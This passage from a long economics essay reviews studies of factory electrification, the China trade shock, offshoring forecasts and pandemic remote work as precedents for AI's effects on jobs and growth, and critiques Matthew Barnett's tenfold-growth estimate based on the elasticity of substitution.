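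The effects of electricity depended on firm size. Where firms were small in 1890, electricity raised output and employment substantially, but output per worker barely changed until 1930. Where firms were large, output per worker rose sooner and employment grew little. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms faced less competition and kept the savings as profit instead of cutting prices and expanding. Their paper has no direct measure of profit margins, so it uses average firm size as a proxy for market power.

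### Individual factories in North Carolina

Census records on individual factories for these years no longer exist, but North Carolina published its own reports. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) used those reports to follow 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 percent to 83 percent.

Damron compared each mill with itself before and after it electrified, using the other mills to account for general trends. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent. Extra machinery and power explain little of this increase, so Damron credits better-organized factories. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it, while mills that also kept steam or water power did no better than mills without electricity. This supports David's argument, although the comparison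 does not follow the same mills over time, and better managers may have been more likely to convert fully.

Mills with water power, which cost little to run, were slower to adopt electricity than mills with steam. Corporations were much more likely to use electricity than individual owners, mainly because they were in different industries and had more capital. The industry electrified faster through the opening of new mills than through the conversion of old ones. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, 117 used electricity.

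Together these results resolve much of the disagreement. Factories were slow to adopt electricity because old buildings and equipment held them back, as David argued, and because many had no cheap supply, as Fiszbein and colleagues argued. Those that fully adopted it benefited within years.

Workers' gains were uneven. In the cotton mills, the highest wages rose by about 4.5 percent for men and 3 percent for women, and the lowest did not change. For other industries Damron had total wage bills, and the estimates depend heavily on the comparison:

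| Comparison of factories with and without electricity | Output per worker | Average wage | Labor's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same industry and year | +72% | +48% | −3.7 points |
| Also similar in size, capital, power and share of women | +48% | +30% | −2.5 points |
| Same factories in 1915 and 1920 | +25% | +17% | −1.7 points |

The estimates shrink as the comparison improves, which suggests that factories with electricity were already more productive and paid better. The last estimate of the fall in labor's share is too small to distinguish from zero. Damron also notes that following the same factories leaves out new ones, which could be built around electricity from the start.

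### Farmers, machine operators and concrete workers

Electricity also moved people between occupations. In *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (2020), Gaggl, Gray and colleagues digitized army maps of high-voltage lines to study men's jobs across American counties between 1910 and 1940. Companies tended to build lines where demand was high, so the researchers used the terrain's suitability for hydroelectric power as an instrument. In the average county, electrification raised the share of men working as operatives (semi-skilled machine workers) by 3.5 percentage points and lowered the share working as farmers by 2.9 points.

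They then scale these figures up to attribute 54 percent of the national rise in operatives and 26 percent of the national fall in farmers to electricity. This treats a relative effect as an aggregate one, which is safe only if few workers moved between counties. They cite evidence that most of the shift happened within regions.

In *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption*, Morin studied a case where electricity reduced employment. Coal-fired power stations were inefficient in the 1920s and improved rapidly, whereas hydroelectric plants already captured about 90 percent of the water's energy. Electricity prices therefore fell faster in states that relied on coal. Morin used each state's reliance on coal in 1927 as an instrument for electricity prices and compared 630 concrete plants in 1929 and 1935. Cheaper electricity led plants to use more electric machinery and fewer workers,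 with no detectable effect on output. The lower prices explain about 15 percent of the fall in employment at these plants.

The Depression explains the job losses that Morin found in the concrete industry better than industry concentration does. Cheaper production could not raise sales much when few people were building, and the losses were larger in counties where the slump was deeper. The same pattern appeared when telephone exchanges automated. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that Morin found job losses because cement was one of the country's most concentrated industries. But Morin studied concrete, a different industry, and warns that people often confuse the two. The typical concrete plant had 13 workers and sold to nearby customers.

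Morin also estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.2 between electric machinery and manual tasks, so the machines replaced manual work easily. This estimate comes from an ordinary regression, because the instrumental-variable method needed more than one instrument. It also measures something different from the σ in Epoch AI's formula, which relates remote work to in-person work. Machines could replace concrete workers easily while the economy still lacked enough labor for tasks that no machine could do.

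### What else came with cheap hydropower

Studies that use hydropower depend on the exclusion restriction. Damron looked for a valid instrument for electrification but left the candidates out of the main analysis because of doubts about them.

The design used by Fiszbein and colleagues removes any advantage that all of a county's industries shared, such as a navigable river. An advantage specific to power-intensive industries could still bias the estimates. For example, flour and paper mills had long used falling water directly, so good sites for hydroelectric plants might have suited them even without electricity. But in 1880 these industries had no clear lead in the counties that later got plants, and controlling for the size and growth of local manufacturing made little difference to the results.

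Power companies may have supplied money as well as electricity. Damron reports that the Southern Power Company invested in southern cotton mills from 1905 to win customers. He also found signs that a lack of capital kept factories from electrifying. A mill near the company's plants could have received both capital and electricity, and the capital might have raised productivity by itself.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Fiszbein and colleagues calculate that 1 percent more electric horsepower per dollar of output went with 1.5 percent more output per worker. Devine put energy at only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so cheaper power alone cannot explain such a large response. Reorganization may explain most of it, as David would expect, or something else that came with the hydropower may have raised productivity. The estimated increase in electricity use is also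 imprecise, which makes the 1.5 percent figure unreliable.

The other two studies are more exposed to this problem. Gaggl and colleagues do not compare industries within a county, so their estimates could include the effects of dam construction or of federal development programs in river valleys. In Morin's study, states that relied on hydropower may have needed more concrete for dams, which would make concrete plants in coal states look worse for reasons unrelated to electricity prices, but Morin controls for nearby dam construction and gets similar results.

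### From electric motors to AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects will take decades, because organizations and institutions change slowly even when the technology improves fast. They use factory electrification as an example.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) makes a related argument about investment that official statistics miss. Suppose a company's 100 employees each produce $100,000 a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the company around a new technology. Measured output falls from $10 million to $9 million, so productivity appears to drop by 10 percent, although the company has built something valuable. If output later rises to $12 million, the statistics include the gain but not the work that produced it. Measured productivity dips and then climbs,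 like the letter J. The paper estimates that counting such investment related to computers would have made American productivity 15.9 percent higher than the official figure by the end of 2017.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper with data for 2017 and 2021, reports a similar dip among manufacturers that adopted AI, which lowered productivity and profits at first and raised performance later. The electrification studies show no dip, but they could easily have missed one because the census data come at ten-year intervals and Damron's estimate averages all the years after a mill converted.

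AI has spread quickly by the standards of electricity. A quarter of US businesses and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 percent used it daily. These figures include even slight use, so they are not comparable with electricity's share of factory power.

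The two explanations of electricity's delay imply different forecasts for AI. If the main obstacle was access to cheap power, the benefits of AI should spread much faster, because a firm needs little more than an internet connection to use it. If the main obstacle was reorganization, as David argued, much of the delay may still lie ahead. So far the evidence fits David's account better. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large." But AI models have improved so much in the past year that these results partly reflect weaker systems than companies can now buy.

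AI might also shorten the reorganization, as Oks expects. AI systems can already write much of the software a redesigned company would need, and most office work doesn't require a new building. But David warned that a company's data and procedures never wear out, so nothing forces managers to replace them.

In North Carolina, new mills overwhelmingly chose electricity after 1915, while many older ones kept their steam engines. Starting a software or consulting company around AI takes far less capital than building a cotton mill, so new firms could displace old ones faster than they did in textiles.

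## Work moved abroad: offshoring and the China trade shock

Insurance clerks face much the same loss whether a computer or an overseas contractor takes over their work. Either way, their employer saves money, they lose their jobs, and the shops where they spent their wages lose customers. Economists looking for a precedent for AI therefore often turn to the 2000s, when Chinese factories took over much of the production of furniture, clothing and toys. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, says AI is "following the same playbook." The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, notes in *AI versus the China Shock* that the AI shock is so far only potential.

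The China trade shock is one of the best-studied natural experiments in economics. US imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in 2007 dollars. Over the same period, the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent. As with cash machines and tellers, two national trends can coincide for many reasons, so economists needed to compare places that were more and less exposed to the imports.

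### Measuring a town's exposure

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. The zones differed in what their factories made before the imports arrived, and the measure of exposure uses this:

Exposure_i = Σ_j (L_ij / L_j) × (ΔM_j / L_i)

L_ij is zone i's employment in industry j, L_j is the industry's national employment, ΔM_j is the rise in US imports from China in that industry, and L_i is the zone's total employment. Each zone gets a share of an industry's new imports in proportion to its share of that industry's jobs.

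Suppose 500,000 Americans make furniture and furniture imports from China rise by $5 billion. A town with 10,000 workers, 2,000 of them in furniture, has 0.4 percent of the industry's jobs. Its share of the increase is therefore $20 million, which gives it an exposure of $2,000 per worker. A second town also has 10,000 workers and 2,000 factory jobs, but its factories make cement and no cement is imported from China, so its exposure is zero. Because both towns have the same share of workers in manufacturing, the difference in exposure comes only from what their factories make. Autor and colleagues control for the manufacturing share so that their results don't just reflect the long decline of American factories.

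Economists call this a shift-share design, because it combines national shifts (the growth of imports in each industry) with local shares (who worked where).

Imports also respond to American demand. If Americans start buying more furniture, imports and furniture jobs can rise together, which hides the jobs lost to imports. Autor and colleagues therefore used an instrument that replaced US imports from China with imports from China by eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. The instrument also used each zone's employment from ten years earlier. They assumed that changes in China, where factories were becoming more productive and trade barriers were falling, caused the import growth common to all these countries.

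They estimate that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by 0.596 percentage points. The furniture town, with an extra $2,000 per worker and perhaps 15,000 working-age residents, would lose about 180 of its 2,000 factory jobs. Without the instrument, the estimate is only 0.171 points.

Between 2000 and 2007, the employment rate fell 0.8 percentage points more in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th percentile, and weekly earnings fell 0.8 percent more. Residents of exposed zones also claimed more government benefits. The increase in disability payments per person was more than thirty times the increase in payments from the federal program meant for workers who lose their jobs to trade.

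The design has a weakness that matters for AI, because it could attribute job losses from automation to Chinese imports. This would happen if automation was eliminating furniture and clothing jobs in every rich country at once and Chinese firms then filled the gap. Autor and colleagues say they can't categorically reject this possibility, although China's productivity growth and market reforms explain much of its export boom. They also found that the zones later most exposed to Chinese imports gained manufacturing jobs relative to others in the 1970s and had only a small, statistically insignificant relative loss in the 1980s, so the decline did not begin before the imports. Dropping clothing, footwear and textiles from the data changes the estimate from 0.60 to 0.51 points, and dropping computers raises it to 0.68.

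### Places recovered and workers did not

Growth in imports from China leveled off around 2010, which let economists study what happened afterward. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) finds that the exposed zones still had fewer manufacturing jobs, lower employment rates and lower income per person in 2019. Even with high estimates of what consumers saved on cheaper goods, a substantial fraction of zones seem to have ended up with lower average real incomes.

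*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses payroll records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. By 2019, a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 1.4 percent of its initial working-age population, or about one manufacturing worker in seven. It had also gained other jobs equal to 3.5 percent of that population, mostly after 2010. Overall, it had more jobs than it would have had at average exposure, but a smaller share of its residents worked.

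Both can be true because the population grew. Suppose a town has 100 working-age residents and 70 of them have jobs. If it adds 2 jobs and 5 working-age residents, the share with jobs falls from 70 percent to 68.6 percent (72 of 105). Few of the laid-off workers moved away to find work. The new jobs mostly went to other people, many of them US-born Hispanic or foreign-born workers who had been under 18 when the shock began. Former manufacturing workers were more likely to stop working or to take lower-paid jobs outside manufacturing.

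The new jobs also paid less for people of similar skill. In 2000, 84 percent of manufacturing workers were in industries that paid above-average wages for a given worker, compared with 39 percent of everyone else. More than half of the job gains were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, hotels and restaurants. College graduates accounted for over 95 percent of the net increase in employment. Employment among people without degrees started to recover only in 2015.

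As with the telephone operators, the job totals don't show the harm to experienced workers, which in this case extended across whole regions. A forecaster who expects AI to cause a temporary dip in employment should say whether the forecast is about places or the people who lose their jobs.

### From towns to the whole country

The regressions in these studies estimate relative effects. They leave out anything that affected every town equally, so they don't directly measure how many jobs the United States lost.

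Suppose imports close a factory in one town, eliminating 500 jobs, while a second town has no factory that competes with imports. Cheaper goods might also leave every household with more to spend, creating 200 jobs in each town. Or laid-off workers might spend less on products from all over the country, eliminating 200 jobs in each town.

| Effect on both towns | Exposed town | Other town | Gap between them | Total |
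|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper goods add 200 jobs in each | −300 | +200 | 500 | −100 |
| None | −500 | 0 | 500 | −500 |
| Weaker spending costs 200 jobs in each | −700 | −200 | 500 | −900 |

A researcher who compares the towns gets 500 every time, while the true total varies ninefold.

To estimate the national effect, Autor and colleagues assumed the middle row. In the 2013 paper they multiplied the 0.596 points by the national rise in imports from China per worker. They attributed 55 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment between 2000 and 2007 to those imports, and 44 percent of the fall between 1990 and 2007. They also calculated that only 48 percent of the variation in import growth came from Chinese supply rather than American demand. Counting only that part reduces the shares to 26 and 21 percent.

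Other economists model the whole economy, including consumers' gains from lower prices and workers' ability to change industry or state at some cost. Using such a model, Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro found in 2019 that the shock eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, but that the country as a whole gained.

| Estimate for 2000–2007 | Manufacturing jobs lost | Share of the decline |
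|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues, all import growth | about 2 million | 55 percent |
| Autor and colleagues, Chinese supply only | 982,000 | 26 percent |
| Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, whole-economy model | 550,000 | 16 percent |

Estimates for longer periods also vary. In the 2021 paper, import competition explains 55 percent of the fall in the manufacturing employment rate from 2000 to 2019, while Fortune attributes 59.3 percent of the factory jobs lost from 2001 to 2019 to China. An MIT interview with Autor reports a loss of 2.4 million jobs by 2011, 1 million of them in manufacturing.

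*You Autor Know*, from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that readers have widely mistaken a comparison between areas for the overall effect of trade. The economist Marianne Bertrand (2021), commenting on the persistence paper, asked how much of the national decline the shock explains, but said this did not take away from the finding about badly hit communities. Autor and colleagues themselves describe their 2025 estimates as relative effects. Hanson, interviewed about the 2021 paper, said nothing in it challenges the idea that free trade raises GDP.

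The models also have a weakness, because the modeler must decide how easily people move and how many stop working. The 2025 evidence favors models in which few people move between places and joblessness lasts.

For AI, the effects that the comparison removes could be larger than the ones it measures. If AI makes legal advice, software and medical paperwork cheap everywhere, every city gains, and comparing exposed cities with others would show only how the losses are distributed. That would help in planning unemployment insurance but would be nearly useless for forecasting output.

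### A forecast that can be checked

Autor's team measured imports that had already arrived. In 2007 the Princeton economist Alan Blinder tried to predict which jobs would move abroad next, and nearly twenty years later we can compare his list with what happened.

Blinder argued that better communications would let companies send office work abroad as they had sent factory work. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2007) scored 817 occupations on how easily they could be moved abroad, using O*NET, a government-sponsored database of what people do at work. He first asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States, as a child care worker or a dentist does. If so, he counted the job as safe. If not, he asked whether the worker had to be near colleagues, and then whether the whole team had to be in the country. Computer programmers and data entry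 clerks scored 100, the maximum. Most factory jobs scored between 51 and 75.

The size of the forecast depended on where he drew the line:

- Counting scores of 51 and above, 22.2 percent of jobs in 2004 were offshorable, or 28.9 million.
- Counting scores of 37 and above, the share was 25.6 percent.
- Counting scores of 26 and above, it was 29.0 percent, or 37.8 million.

He described these as jobs that could move within a decade or two and made no estimate of how many would.

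Blinder acknowledged that his scores were subjective, and he tested them. A mechanical index built from the same database had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with his scores. He also hired a human resources professional to score the occupations independently. The two scorers agreed on whether an occupation was offshorable at all in 587 of 799 cases, but their rank correlation was 0.38 for the jobs both considered offshorable. For the yes-or-no question, Blinder reports a kappa coefficient, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.79, but the counts in his table give 0.44.

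In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) checked the forecast against a decade of census data. He matched Blinder's scores to 414 occupations and found no relationship between an occupation's score and its job growth. According to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), Ozimek could match 26 of the occupations Blinder rated most offshorable. Of these, 15 added jobs and 11 lost them, for a net loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs. The number of data entry jobs fell, while the number of actuaries grew.

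The scores did predict working from home. People in high-scoring occupations were more likely to do it in 2017, and it had increased most in those occupations over the previous decade. Blinder had correctly identified jobs that people could do at a distance, which the pandemic later confirmed on a much larger scale, but employers mostly kept the work in the country. Simanaitis Says (2019) reports that he told the New York Times he had "missed the boat" on this.

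Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, a marketplace for remote freelancers, so he had a professional interest in good news about remote work. His data are public, though, and the job counts are easy to check. The larger problem is that comparing occupations is no more reliable than comparing towns. Demand for programmers was growing quickly for other reasons, so offshoring could have slowed that growth without causing a decline. People also move between occupations. Liu and Trefler (2017) built a model to account for this in *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*. Their earlier study of 1996 to 2006 found that sending service work to China and India had minimal effects on American workers, which is consistent with Ozimek's results.

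Researchers usually make AI exposure scores the way Blinder made his, by judging from a description of an occupation's tasks whether the technology could do them. His record suggests that such a score can be right about the technology and still be a poor guide to job losses, because it leaves out cost, quality, the effort of reorganizing, and whether employers will find some other use for the technology. Similarly, Autor and colleagues found in their 2013 China paper that actual imports predicted a zone's losses of manufacturing jobs, but an index of how offshorable its occupations were did not. Measures of how much AI firms in an industry really use should therefore forecast better than measures of what AI could do.

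Offshoring stalled partly for reasons that may not apply to AI, so highly exposed jobs could still be at risk. Ozimek notes that American clients value a shared language and culture, and Blinder mentions reports that Indian companies were running short of skilled staff. AI models already write fluent American English, and a company with enough computers can start ten thousand copies of one in an afternoon.

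### Workers who arrive

Unlike offshoring, immigration brings cheaper labor to the town. Card's study of Miami after the 1980 Mariel boatlift from Cuba found no harm to less educated residents. George Borjas of Harvard disputed this in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017). He looked only at non-Hispanic men of prime working age without a high school diploma, the group most likely to compete with the migrants, and found that their wages fell by 10 to 30 percent.

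Borjas's sample was very small. Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov found no fall in wages when they used a larger survey and a broader definition of the group. Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt noted that the Census Bureau had begun to reach more low-earning Black men in those same years, which would lower the average wage in the sample even if nobody's pay changed. Borjas replied that wages fell even after he adjusted for race. After decades of debate about a 7 percent increase in one city's workers in one year, economists still disagree about the sign of the effect on the most exposed group, so the boatlift is weak support for any confident forecast that AI will raise or lower wages.

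### Where the analogy breaks down

Migrants spend their pay, much of it locally. If 1,000 of them earn $20,000 each, they bring $20 million of new income to the town, and some of it pays for the work of existing residents. An AI system that did the same work for $1 million would not buy groceries or rent apartments. The other $19 million would go to the company's owners or, through lower prices, to its customers. Those owners and customers may live elsewhere or save more of the money, so the town's shops can lose sales even if the country as a whole is better off.

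Trade also gives a partner country money it can spend. In the 2013 paper's model, if China had bought as much as it sold, jobs in exporting industries would have made up for the American jobs lost to imports. But US exports to China grew from $10 billion in 1992 to only $57 billion in 2007, far less than imports. Germany and Switzerland sold China much more and lost fewer manufacturing jobs. American companies buy most of their AI from other American companies, so the payments become income for American shareholders, engineers and builders of data centers. A country that buys its AI from abroad is closer to the position of the United States in 2001, and its losses will depend partly on what the sellers buy from it in return.

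The supply of offshore workers was also limited. More than 150 million people moved from the Chinese countryside to the cities, but the shock still ended. China's share of the manufactured goods Americans bought rose from 2.0 percent in 2000 to 7.9 percent in 2007, then stayed about the same for a decade. Hiring more offshore workers raises their wages and makes offshoring less attractive, whereas greater use of AI pays for more chips, and the cost of a given task has so far fallen. Exposed towns had ten years of stable competition in which to add jobs in hospitals and schools. Workers facing AI may not get that pause, because the systems competing with them keep improving.

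The affected places would differ too. Digital Planet's *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, an analysis from Tufts University, identifies white-collar cities as the next to suffer. Much of the harm to factory towns came from workers not moving, and the college graduates in white-collar cities move more readily than people without degrees. But moving will help much less if AI reduces office work in most big cities at the same time, whereas a laid-off furniture maker could have moved to a city where office employment was growing.

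## The pandemic switch to remote work

Remote work had been growing slowly in the jobs Blinder rated most offshorable until the spring of 2020, when about a third of American workers switched to it within weeks. Infection and lockdowns forced the change, so it didn't depend on whether remote work suited a firm. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett treated the switch as a natural experiment and used it to forecast that the American economy would probably grow about tenfold if AI automated all remote work.

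### From lockdowns to a growth forecast

Barnett expects AI to automate remote work before physical work, because robots have improved more slowly than language models.

He first measured how much remote work there is by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label every task in O*NET, the database Blinder also used. He checked a small random sample of the labels by hand. The model labeled about 34 percent of tasks as remote. These tasks are spread across the economy, and the five most important tasks are all remote in only 13 percent of occupations.

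Real GDP fell by 9.2 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, as the pandemic moved a third of workers out of their workplaces. Barnett argues that the fall would have been far larger if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Millions of people also stopped working altogether, which he thinks could account for much of the fall.

The formula from the first section shows the logic. Suppose 6 of every 100 workers were remote before the pandemic and 39 were remote afterward, with nobody losing a job. If the weight on remote work is its initial share, 0.06, output changes as follows:

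| σ | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 percent |
| 1 | 25 percent |
| 4 | 10 percent |
| 10 | 4 percent |

On this reasoning, a fall of 9.2 percent implies a σ between 4 and 5, or higher if layoffs caused part of the fall. Barnett fitted the formula to American data since 2008 and got a σ of 12.9. He says to take that number "with a huge grain of salt," and he relies mainly on the broader point that σ seems to be well above 1.

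The pessimistic σ of 0.5 in his forecast comes from research on how readily people substitute other goods for food. He thinks the optimistic value of 10 is more likely.

### What the formula gives

In this example, α is 0.34, remote work (R) and in-person work (N) both start at 1, and AI multiplies R by 1,000 while N stays fixed. If σ is 10, ρ is 0.9, and 1,000 to the power of 0.9 is about 501. The bracket is then 0.34 × 501 + 0.66, or about 171. Raising that to the power of 1/0.9 gives about 303, so output rises about 300-fold.

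With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is 1/(0.34/1,000 + 0.66), or 1.51. In-person work has become the bottleneck.

Barnett also assumes that about half of the displaced remote workers move to in-person jobs. Of every 100 workers, 34 are remote, so 17 move and the in-person workforce grows from 66 to 83. If those 17 are as productive as the existing in-person workers, N rises to 1.26. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level.

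| | Remote work × 100 | Remote work × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, nobody moves | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| σ = 0.5, half of displaced workers move | 1.89 | 1.90 |
| σ = 10, nobody moves | 31 | 303 |
| σ = 10, half of displaced workers move | 31 | 303 |

When σ is low, in-person work is scarce, so each additional in-person worker raises the limit on output. This is how output doubles in Barnett's pessimistic scenario. When σ is high, AI can substitute for nearly all work, and 17 more people in in-person jobs make no visible difference to output.

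The assumption that only half move may be too cautious. Most occupations mix remote and in-person tasks, so many workers could shift to in-person work without changing jobs. A nurse whose paperwork disappears, for example, can spend that time with patients. If all the freed time went to in-person work, output would reach 2.3 times its starting level with σ at 0.5.

A tenfold rise over a decade means growth of more than 25 percent a year, and the 303-fold rise in the table would mean 77 percent. Barnett's formula leaves out any gain from AI speeding up research, which he considers a conservative choice.

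### What the fall in GDP can show

The weakest step is inferring σ from the fall in GDP, because R means different things in the estimate and in the forecast. In the estimate, R is the number of people working from home, which increased several-fold in 2020. In the forecast, R is the amount of work that people could do from home, wherever they actually do it. An accountant who started working from home in March 2020 added to R in the first sense but not in the second, because the work itself stayed the same.

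The amount of remote work, as the forecast defines it, barely changed in 2020, while in-person work fell because restaurants, theaters and shops closed. But we can learn little about σ from a modest change, as the table in the first section showed. Suppose in-person work fell by 14 percent while remote work stayed the same. With α at 0.34, output falls by 9.7 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 9.3 percent if σ is 10. Both figures are close to the actual fall in output.

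GDP is also hard to interpret because the US government spent heavily in 2020 to support households and firms, and output might have fallen much further otherwise. In Barnett's defense, stimulus can keep customers spending but can't replace in-person work such as cooking in a restaurant, so it could have prevented a further collapse in demand without hiding a shortage of that work. Still, the national data cannot separate the effect of the spending from the effect of remote work, because both arrived everywhere at about the same time. There was no unaffected group of places for comparison, unlike in the studies of Chinese towns.

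Another objection is that the tasks that moved home were the easiest to move. Programmers could work from home, but cooks and cleaners couldn't. Barnett accordingly claims only that a large share of tasks, "perhaps more than a third," substitute easily for remote ones. His optimistic scenario, however, applies a σ of 10 to the remaining tasks as well. To get a tenfold increase, abundant remote work has to make up for a shortage of work that couldn't be done from home.

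GDP may also have missed a decline in quality. Barnett gives the example of doctors replacing clinic visits with video calls, which official statistics may have counted as equal to clinic visits even if they were worse. He therefore looks for estimates of σ that don't depend on the pandemic. In a review of 682 estimates from 72 studies, most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor fell between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias raised the elasticity to about 4.

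Skilled labor is a rough stand-in for remote work, though, because surgeons and nurses are skilled but work in person. The pessimistic proxy, the elasticity between food and other goods, is also rough. It describes what people buy, so there is no strong reason to treat 0.5 as a lower limit on how easily firms can swap one kind of worker for another.

Barnett also considers an objection to his own argument, that output may have held up because most office work could always be done at home and people commuted for only a small gain in productivity. In that case, the pandemic is evidence of a large α rather than a high σ. He replies that the conclusion is the same, because a larger share of remote work leaves more for AI to automate.

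His reply supports a large gain but not a tenfold one. With σ at 0.5, unlimited remote work multiplies output by 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when α is 0.34 and 2 when α is 0.5. A tenfold gain would require an α of 0.9, or still 0.75 if half of all displaced workers moved to in-person jobs.

Barnett's forecast depends on whether people can do a task remotely, whether AI can do it, and whether more remote work can make up for a lack of in-person work. Better-designed studies of remote work mainly help answer the first question.

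### Can people do the work at a distance?

In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used O*NET surveys to rule out jobs that clearly require a workplace, such as those that involve daily outdoor work or operating vehicles. That left 37 percent of American jobs, which paid 46 percent of all wages. The share that could be done at home was 80 percent in professional and scientific services and 4 percent in hotels and restaurants. When they instead judged each occupation themselves, the overall share was 32 percent.

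Dingel and Neiman call their estimate that 37 percent of US jobs can be done at home an upper bound, because they ignored many things that make working from home difficult but not impossible. Their method counts 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home. Teachers did so in 2020, but few parents would want to make it permanent. Fewer occupations pass Barnett's test, which asks what AI agents might soon automate, and he thinks this is because Dingel and Neiman used a looser standard.

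Dingel and Neiman also warned against using their count to estimate how much an economy under lockdown would produce. People may be more or less productive at home, and jobs that people can do at home probably depend on jobs they can't.

The effect of location on productivity is easiest to see when output is simple to count. Before the pandemic, a Fortune 500 retailer employed both remote and on-site call-center staff, and its phone system randomly assigned calls from the same queue to the two groups. Emanuel and Harrington (2024) found in *Working Remotely?* that the remote staff answered 12 percent fewer calls per hour.

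That gap could mean that working from home makes people slower, or that slower workers choose remote jobs. The pandemic made it possible to tell these explanations apart, because the retailer closed its offices in April 2020 and everyone worked from home. The staff who were already remote became the comparison group, since they faced the same pandemic and surge in online shopping but did not change where they worked.

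Before the offices closed, remote workers answered 88 calls for every 100 that on-site workers answered. Once everyone was remote, the former on-site workers answered about 96, after adjusting for the general surge in calls. Emanuel and Harrington attribute this 4-point drop to working from home. The remaining 8-point gap persisted even though everyone was remote, so it reflects who had chosen remote jobs.

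This interpretation assumes the pandemic affected the two groups equally in other ways. Emanuel and Harrington's 2023 draft tests this by looking for similar shifts at other times, including the previous holiday rush, and finds none. It also reports some loss of quality. Customers of workers who had moved home spent about 11 percent longer on hold, and about 2.5 percent more of them had to call back within two days. The workers also spent about 19 fewer minutes a month in training.

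However, a June 2021 draft of the same study found that working remotely raised productivity by 7 to 8 percent. Later versions dropped the 2018 data, which lacked records of workers' schedules, and found a loss. An earlier randomized trial at a Chinese travel agency, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found a gain of 13 percent. These results put the effect on call-center productivity between a small loss and a moderate gain, which supports Barnett's view that many workers could leave the office with little loss of output.

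Eberly, Haskel and Mizen (2021), in *"Potential Capital," Working From Home, and Economic Resilience*, estimated how much working from home helped whole economies. They studied seven rich countries in the second quarter of 2020 and measured changes in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small. Hours worked in workplaces fell by nearly 30 log points. Labor accounts for about two-thirds of output, so that fall alone should have cut output by about 20 log points. They used electricity consumption to estimate that the use of workplace buildings and equipment also fell, which should have cut output by another 7 or so.

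The total implied a fall of about 26 log points, but output fell by 14. People working at home accounted for about 8 points of the difference, and the home offices, computers and internet connections they used accounted for about 3. *“Potential capital”, working from home and economic resilience* (2026), a new version of the paper covering 13 countries, has a similar result, with output falling by 12 log points instead of the implied 21.

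These figures come from an accounting exercise that assumes an hour of work at home is worth as much as an hour in the office, which the call-center results suggest is roughly right for some jobs. For continental Europe, Eberly and colleagues also had to estimate how many of the people at home were working, using British data on furloughs, in which the government paid companies to keep idle workers on their books.

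The accounting favors the explanation that Barnett treats as the alternative, which is that output held up because people kept doing much of their office work at home. Output fell where the work could not be done from home. In British hotels and restaurants, for example, very few people worked from home, and firms furloughed their staff.

### Can AI do the work?

When a retailer's call-center workers moved home in 2020, the retailer kept the same people, with the same training and product knowledge. An AI system would replace them. The switch to remote work is therefore no evidence about whether AI could do their jobs, and Barnett has to assume that the remote tasks are the ones AI will automate.

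The call center results suggest why some remote tasks may be harder to hand over than others. The retailer's simplest queue handled questions like when a couch would arrive, and its hardest handled problems like a couch that had only partly arrived. Junior workers, who took easier calls, improved after they started working from home. The overall decline came from workers with more than six months at the company, who tended to take harder calls. In a company survey, workers complained that colleagues didn't answer messages and managers were hard to reach.

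To handle the harder calls, an AI system would also need information and decisions from other people. It could take over the simple ones well before then, so a single count of remote tasks doesn't show how much they vary in difficulty. Evidence on which tasks AI can do has to come from studies of AI.

Barnett's forecast also requires an enormous number of AI workers. He assumes that each one needs 10^14 operations per second, so ten billion of them would need computing power equal to about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips running at full efficiency. He thinks the world could have that much capacity in the early 2030s.

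But a thousandfold increase in American remote work would be equivalent to about 54 billion people, not ten billion, since the United States has roughly 160 million workers and 34 percent of their work is equivalent to about 54 million people. That would take about five times as many chips as the ten billion target, or somewhat fewer if a system that runs around the clock can do the work of several people. A hundredfold increase would need about a tenth as many chips as the thousandfold one, and with σ at 10 it would still raise output 31-fold.

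### Can more remote work replace in-person work?

The answer depends on σ. Two groups of economists have estimated an elasticity between work at home and work in the office more carefully than a national time series allows.

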